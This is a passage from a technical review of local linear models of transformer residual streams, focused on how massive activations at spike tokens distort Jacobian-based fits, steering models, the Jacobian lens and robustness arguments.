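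In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers as dynamical systems of this kind and found that the layer-to-layer updates collapse to a few directions late in the network. They also trained networks that reuse two or three blocks to imitate all the layers of DINOv2. The two-block version kept 96 percent of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet. The training loss adds up the errors of all tokens, so a token with a very large norm could dominate it.

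They did, however, track different tokens separately. The class token, which collects information for classifying the image, changed direction sharply in the last layers, while the image patches moved together towards a common direction. For small models, Jacobs and colleagues also reported separate R² values for both token types. Separate scores can reveal failures that a pooled score hides, but they don't necessarily isolate spike tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, for example, the massive activations all occur in a register, which is neither a class token nor a patch.

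Averaging states before the analysis doesn't remove the problem either. In a 128-token text, the spike token contributes a vector of length 23 to the average. If the ordinary tokens point in unrelated directions, together they contribute a vector of length only about 2.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe the method of Jacobs and colleagues as dynamic mode decomposition on averaged states. They point out that this method, the fitted maps of Fu and colleagues, and their own exact Jacobians all show a progressive narrowing to a few directions. Their Jacobians use only the last token of each text, which excludes the first token's spike, so the narrowing they measured can't come from pooling that token with the rest. But the Jacobians describe how small changes spread, so they don't confirm that the states themselves vary in only a few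 directions.

### Dropping, standardising or separating

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token from the fit. The token has to stay in the model's input, because removing a BOS token there usually moves the massive activations to the next token. Choosing which tokens to drop by position alone is unreliable. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline is also a spike token, and in a 128-token text it would account for 91 percent of the remaining tokens' total squared length. Dropping tokens whose vectors exceed a length limit works better, although researchers have to choose the limit for each model and layer.

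A map fitted without spike tokens can't predict what happens to them, so it can't be used to study the effects of removing them. It can still capture part of their influence on other tokens, because the constant b includes the nearly constant vector that attention sinks add to the residual stream, as long as attention to the sink doesn't vary much.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how well the similarities between word vectors matched human judgments after this and other corrections. Standardising helped most consistently, failing only in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Removing the seven largest principal components worked poorly in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Comparing the ranks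 of coordinates instead of their values helped in every layer, but often less than standardising, and ranks are not a linear function of the state.

Standardising fixes the score for linear maps but does not always fix the fit. If one token in 128 has a huge value at some coordinate, that value becomes about 11.3 standard deviations however large it was, so the token no longer dominates. But the largest spike coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of about 225, which reduces ordinary variation of 0.4 to 0.002. Errors at ordinary tokens on that coordinate then barely affect the score. Standardising also gives coordinates with little variation the same weight as important ones.

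An unrestricted least-squares fit with enough data makes the same predictions with or without standardising, because its coefficients can offset any rescaling of the coordinates. The false value of 45 at the step-up layer would therefore remain. Standardising changes the predictions only if the fit is restricted, for example to a small number of directions.

Fitting spike and ordinary tokens separately avoids this error and keeps both groups. The spike tokens hardly need a matrix. Their states are so similar that a constant vector describes most of them well, as the success of mean replacement suggests. They also vary too little for a fit to determine how the layer would respond to other changes.

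If two groups of tokens get separate linear maps, the layer no longer has a single matrix whose eigenvalues researchers can study or which they can multiply with the matrices of other layers. They also need a nonlinear rule to assign each token to a group. At the step-up layer, this rule must pick out the tokens that are about to spike while their vectors still have ordinary lengths. An intervention that shrinks a massive activation can also move a token from one group towards the other, into a range that neither map was fitted to.

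## How far does a local linear model hold around these tokens?

A local linear model can stay accurate for much larger changes at a spike token than at an ordinary token, provided the massive activations stay near their usual size, but it can't predict what happens when they disappear. Published linear models of the residual stream provide little evidence about this, because most use only the last token of a text or average over many tokens. A change at a spike token also affects later tokens through attention, and a model of a single token's residual stream leaves out this effect.

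### What the published models cover

Researchers have built local linear models for different purposes. Fernando and Guitchounts compute exact layer Jacobians to study how small changes spread through the network. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) rewrites a model's entire computation for one text as a set of matrices, called detached Jacobians. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses Jacobians to steer what a model writes.

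The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many texts to find directions that a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses what it measures.

| Model | Tokens used | Guarantee | Scale of the error |
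|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer Jacobian | Last token, run alone | Correct for vanishingly small changes | Not scored on finite changes |
| Detached Jacobian | Every input token | Reproduces the output for one text | Spread of the output's coordinates |
| Steering model | Last token | Error grows at most with the square of the change | Average size of the layer's activations |
| Jacobian lens | Average over positions and later tokens | None for any single text | Not scored as a prediction |

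### Exact Jacobians of single layers

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 WikiText passages. Multiplying Llama's 32 matrices together estimates how a small change before the first layer alters the final state. They define the effective rank of such a product as the exponential of the singular-value entropy from the previous section. It was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. They conclude that only about seven of 4,096 directions persist through all the layers.

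Effective rank measures how unequal the gains are, so a low value does not mean that only a few directions survive. If a network amplified seven directions 300-fold and passed the other 4,089 through unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7.6, even though no direction shrank.

The inequality comes from training. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after. The inequality also depends on how directions feed into one another, which the eigenvalues don't capture. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this coupling from each layer's average Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Replacing the coupling with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216.

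These matrices describe a somewhat artificial situation, because Fernando and Guitchounts recorded each last token's state in its full text but then passed it through the layer alone. The token could attend only to itself, so its attention weight was 1 in every head. In the full text, a head might give the token 2 percent of its attention and the first token most of the rest. The isolated calculation would then make the path through the token's own value vector 50 times too strong. It also leaves out the nearly constant vector from the attention sink, so the feed-forward block receives a different state than it normally would.

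This matters especially in early layers, where a first token becomes a spike token because it attends only to itself. The effective rank fell most steeply in these layers. Some of that fall could come from running the tokens alone, and repeating the calculation with the full text would show how much.

### Exact for one text

Golden's method fixes part of each nonlinear step at the value it has for a given text. In RMSNorm it fixes the divisor, in the feed-forward block the output of SiLU, and in attention the attention weights. The rest of the computation is linear, so the output y for that text is

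y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the initial vector of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. The sum includes the BOS token, whose matrix has the largest singular values. Golden divided the standard deviation of the error by that of the output and found a ratio of about one in a million with 32-bit numbers, or one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers.

The matrices are this precise only for the text used to build them, and Golden notes that they become very different a short distance away. The ordinary Jacobian failed to reproduce the output in the same test, but Golden multiplied it by the input without adding the constant f(h₀) − Jh₀. With that constant, any matrix J reproduces the output at h₀, so an exact match there is not evidence that a linear model predicts changes well.

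For the LLaMA2-7B example, the table shows the predicted and true changes in the normalised vector when both spikes of the first token change together.

| Change to both spikes | Detached Jacobian | Ordinary Jacobian | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by 10 percent | 6.4 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Set to zero | 64 | 0.55 | 90 |

The detached matrix overestimates the small change more than 100-fold because it doesn't account for the divisor growing with the spikes. For zeroing, the predicted distance is more accurate, but the predicted vector is wrong, with a length of 0.55 instead of 64.

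In the step-up block, the detached matrix underestimates changes instead. The block's output is roughly the product of two factors that rise together, and the detached matrix holds one of them fixed, which halves the slope. If the input's component along the direction s grows by 1 percent, the spike grows by about 2 percent, but the detached matrix predicts 1 percent.

In a pilot test, Golden applied matrices from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to other prompts and mixed the result into a later layer. Qwen 3 8B then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices evidently encoded the concept, but the test doesn't show that they predict how the model responds to other text.

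### One matrix for many texts

Computing a new Jacobian for every text is slow, so Skifstad and colleagues reuse one per layer. They write the final token's state at layer k as zₖ and approximate its path through the network by

zₖ₊₁ − z̄ₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(zₖ − z̄ₖ) + uₖ

Here z̄ₖ is the average state over a set of example texts, Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian at that average, and uₖ is the steering vector. Because Aₖ differs between layers, this is a linear time-varying model, with depth in place of time.

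If the layer is smooth enough, the linear model's error for a change δ is at most ½Lₖ‖δ‖² near the operating point, where Lₖ is an upper bound on the layer's curvature. Skifstad and colleagues combined these errors into a bound for the whole network. In Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviations stayed below this bound at every layer. But the researchers estimated Lₖ from the largest error in a sample of runs, so the bound is reliable only for deviations similar to those in the sample.

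They also divided the deviations by the average size of the layer's activations, which would be misleading at a spike token. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a prediction that omitted all 4,094 ordinary coordinates would have an error of only 0.9 percent by this measure. Their tests use the final token, which avoids this extreme case, but the same problem can arise in models with large values at every token.

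One study compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B to justify reusing one matrix. Their similarity (from 0 to 1) reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for texts about the same concept. The measure compares the Jacobians' main output directions and ignores their input directions, so two matrices could score 1 even if they respond to completely different changes in the input.

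An average state can also be a poor operating point, because averaging states that point in different directions produces a state shorter than they are. If pairs of states have a cosine similarity of 0.25, the average is half as long, which doubles the gain of RMSNorm. Spike tokens largely avoid this problem because their states are nearly identical.

Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 5.14 to 0.12 percent. A simpler controller without Jacobians reduced it to 0.66 percent, so much of the benefit came from measuring the state at each layer and correcting it. Such a controller can succeed even with a fairly inaccurate linear model, because each new measurement lets it correct earlier errors.

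The Jacobian lens goes further and averages over texts, token positions and later tokens. In Ostrow and colleagues' notation, it starts from the derivatives

K = ∂h(L, t+τ) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

which measure how a change at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state τ tokens later. Unlike the single-token models, the lens therefore includes effects that travel through attention. The definition treats the first token like any other.

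Ostrow and colleagues show that the averaged Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. Its gain in a given direction is the average size of the response multiplied by how well the responses agree across later tokens and by how well they agree across contexts. A direction with a strong effect in every text can therefore vanish from the average if its effects in different texts cancel out. They confirmed the theory on small artificial tasks and showed that, in four open language models, the singular values of the average differ visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

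They also reject an argument that the lens approximates a least-squares map from hidden states to outputs. This approximation would follow if hidden states had a Gaussian distribution, but massive activations are far too large to fit one.

In the step-up example from the previous section, least squares gave a gain of 112 along the first token's input direction, and the average of exact Jacobians would be far below that. RMSNorm removes any small change along that direction, so the first token's exact Jacobian has a gain of only 1 there, from the skip connection.

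### Large values and linear regions

None of these models explains whether large values make a network more or less linear. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that large values make a network more linear around its inputs, and therefore harder to mislead with small, deliberately chosen changes.

The argument starts from networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron computes w · x + b from its input x and switches on or off at the boundary where this sum crosses zero. Between these boundaries, the network does exactly the same thing as multiplying its input by a fixed matrix and adding a constant.

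Local complexity measures how many boundaries lie near an input. Fahradyan and colleagues choose 12 perpendicular directions and take a small step both ways along each, using a step length of 0.005 for the language models. They then pass the resulting 24 points through the network. The local complexity is the number of neurons, across all layers, whose sum is positive at some of these points and negative at others, so a low value means the network probably stays linear over the whole neighbourhood.

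Their main proposition gives a size at which a massive activation keeps a layer's boundaries at a distance. Let xₖ be the massive activation, x₋ₖ the same vector with that coordinate set to zero, and wᵢ and bᵢ the weights and bias of neuron i. For some η between 0 and 1, the proposition assumes that

‖x₋ₖ‖ < η|xₖ| and |wᵢₖ| > η‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖ for every neuron i

The first condition requires the massive activation to dominate its vector. The second requires every neuron to give it enough weight. The vector is then more than δ away from every boundary in the layer if

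|xₖ| > maxᵢ (δ‖wᵢ‖ + |bᵢ|) / (|wᵢₖ| − η‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖)

The proof uses the distance from x to a boundary, |wᵢ · x + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖. The massive activation contributes a term of size |wᵢₖ||xₖ| to the numerator, and under the two conditions the other coordinates can't fully cancel it. A theorem extends the result to a whole network with skip connections, where the required size of the activation grows with depth because each layer can enlarge the neighbourhood.

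The second condition is very hard for LLaMA2-7B to meet. The second spike is 59 percent as large as the first, so η would have to exceed 0.59, and every neuron would need a weight on one coordinate that is more than 0.59 times the length of the vector of its other weights. Treating the two spikes as a single direction lowers the minimum η to about 0.009, but about 40 percent of neurons with random weights would still violate the condition. The condition is only sufficient, so large values could still move most boundaries away when a minority of neurons violate it.

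### Zeroing and robustness

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea by zeroing the largest activations in three transformers. They also attacked the models with small changes to the image or to the token embeddings and measured how many predictions stayed the same.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
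| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest values raised local complexity in all three models, most sharply in the small GPT trained on Shakespeare. Local complexity fell and robustness rose as the largest activations grew during the training of Pythia-1.4B.

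This is good evidence that the large values affect local complexity, but weaker evidence that they exist to provide robustness. The random control matches only the number of activations, not the size of the change. The small GPT also lost more than half its accuracy, and a damaged model may change its predictions easily because it has little confidence in any of them.

Fahradyan and colleagues found these large values at every token in GPT and Pythia, so the values resemble outlier dimensions more than the massive activations of LLaMA2. They note this difference and leave the LLaMA2 pattern for later work. They also trained their own transformers without weight decay, which tends to make large activations larger.

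### Does the proof cover normalisation?

The theorem describes a fully connected ReLU network with skip connections. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a transformer's attention and normalisation. In an experiment close to the theorem's setting, they used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Zeroing the dominant input to its last layer raised the number of linear regions in a two-dimensional slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

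Normalisation changes the argument. Because it caps every coordinate, a larger spike can't keep moving the normalised vector away from the boundaries.

A similar result still holds in the residual stream. The feed-forward blocks in the Llama models have no biases, so a boundary lies where w · h = 0, and dividing h by a positive number doesn't change the sign. The distance from h to the boundary is

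‖h‖ |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between h and w. For a neuron with a cosine of 0.1, the distance is about 2.6 at an ordinary token of length 25.6 and about 297 at a spike token of length 2,968. Larger values therefore do push the boundaries away in absolute terms, but not relative to the length of the hidden state.

The block can be nonlinear even far from the boundaries, because RMSNorm is curved everywhere and the SiLU function in the Llama models bends smoothly instead of switching at a boundary. A local linear model can therefore be inaccurate even where local complexity is low.

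Normalisation may also explain part of the experimental result. Zeroing large values reduces the hidden state's norm, so the next normalisation step scales it up more. The 24 test points then spread further apart and cross more boundaries, even if the boundaries are no closer. Measuring how far the points spread would separate this effect from any change in how close the boundaries are.

### A wide range that stops short of removal

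For RMSNorm alone, the range can be calculated. When a change δ is small compared with the hidden state h, the relative error of the Jacobian's prediction is at most about

‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

The linear model therefore stays within 10 percent error for changes of up to about 297 at the spike token, but only 2.6 at the ordinary token. The curvature constant L in Skifstad and colleagues' bound is inversely proportional to the square of the length. For RMSNorm, L is about 0.11 at the ordinary token and 0.0000084 at the spike token, which is 13,400 times smaller.

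Zeroing both spikes changes the hidden state by a vector as long as the state itself, which is far outside this range. With the small constant L from the intact state, the formula ½L‖δ‖² bounds the linear model's error in the normalised vector at 37, but the true error is about 90. The constant is too small because the curvature rises as the spikes shrink. Using the highest curvature on the way to zero gives a valid bound of about 500,000, which is useless because two normalised vectors can never be more than 128 apart.

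Recomputing the Jacobian along the way helps only if the steps are well chosen. If a researcher shrinks the spikes to zero in ten equal steps and adds up the changes predicted at the start of each step, the total is about 8.5 degrees instead of 90, because almost the entire turn happens in the last step. Shrinking the spikes by 10 percent of their current size each time keeps each step's error near 10 percent, but it takes 66 steps to reduce them to a thousandth of their original size.

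Because of the division by ‖h‖, a large value can widen the region in which a linear model works and still make that model useless for predicting the effect of removing the value.

### Effects on later tokens

A single-token model holds the activations at all other tokens fixed. This is reasonable for the last token, since no later token can attend to it. For the first token, the model omits the effect on later tokens, which is why the massive activations there are important.

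Let s be a spike token and t a later token. If position encoding is ignored, the derivative of one head's output at t with respect to the state of s is

∂outputₜ/∂hₛ = aₜₛ (W_V + (vₛ − outputₜ) qₜᵀ W_K / √m) J

where J is the Jacobian of RMSNorm at the spike token. The first term in the brackets is the change in the sink's value vector, and the second comes from the change in the attention weights. Both are multiplied by the low gain in J, but also by the attention aₜₛ, which can be large.

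In the earlier example of a head with 1,000 tokens, the spike token is the sink and receives 89 percent of the attention, while every other token receives about 0.011 percent. Multiplying each token's attention by its RMSNorm gain gives 0.019 for the spike token and 0.00027 for any other token. Through this head's values, a small change at the spike token can therefore affect a later token about 70 times as much as a change of equal length at an ordinary token. Small changes at the spike token have little effect in its own stream, but they may still influence the rest of the text more than small changes elsewhere.

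A full Jacobian of one layer has a block for each token's effect on itself and on every later token. For a 128-token text in LLaMA2-7B, that is 8,256 blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. To study changes at the first token, researchers need only the 128 blocks that describe its effect on itself and on the tokens after it. But these blocks describe only the effects of small changes, so they would miss the collapse of the attention sink.

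### Building a model that includes spike tokens

For most purposes, the safest choice is to hold the massive activations at their average values and linearise around them. This loses little, because replacing them with their means barely affects the tested models. The linear model then describes how the other coordinates and tokens respond while these activations stay fixed.

A local linear model around these tokens needs a constant term. In layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block cancels the massive activations, but the size of its output hardly depends on the size of the activations it receives. A Jacobian without the constant term would therefore predict that the largest activation is about 2,557 after the layer, when it should be nearly zero.

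With the constant included, the linear model is accurate when the spikes are intact but fails when they are already gone. It would then predict that the block still writes its full cancelling values, leaving about −2,557. The real block's output depends on the direction of its normalised input, and without the spikes it would probably write nothing that large.

Using separate linear models for spike and ordinary tokens avoids mixing their very different gains. A study of removal needs at least one more model, built around the first token after its spikes are removed, because that token has a different history from an ordinary word mid-sentence. Later tokens also need new operating points, since they have lost the sink's contribution. One set of models can describe small changes before removal and another can describe small changes after it, but finding the effect of the removal itself requires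 running the network.

Whatever the model, researchers should state its range as a fraction of the hidden state's length and report it separately for each type of token. They can check that range by making real changes of several sizes, in both directions, and running the rest of the network. A useful score for a prediction Jδ is

‖f(h₀ + δ) − f(h₀) − Jδ‖ / ‖f(h₀ + δ) − f(h₀) − δ‖

The denominator is the part of the response that the layer adds to the skip connection, so a model that predicts only the skip connection scores 1. Dividing by the length of a spike token's state instead could make that same model look almost perfect. When the layer adds almost nothing, the ratio becomes unstable and the absolute error is more informative.

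The same check should cover later tokens and the final next-token probabilities, because a prediction can be accurate for the first token's state and still miss a small change in attention that adds up over many heads and layers.
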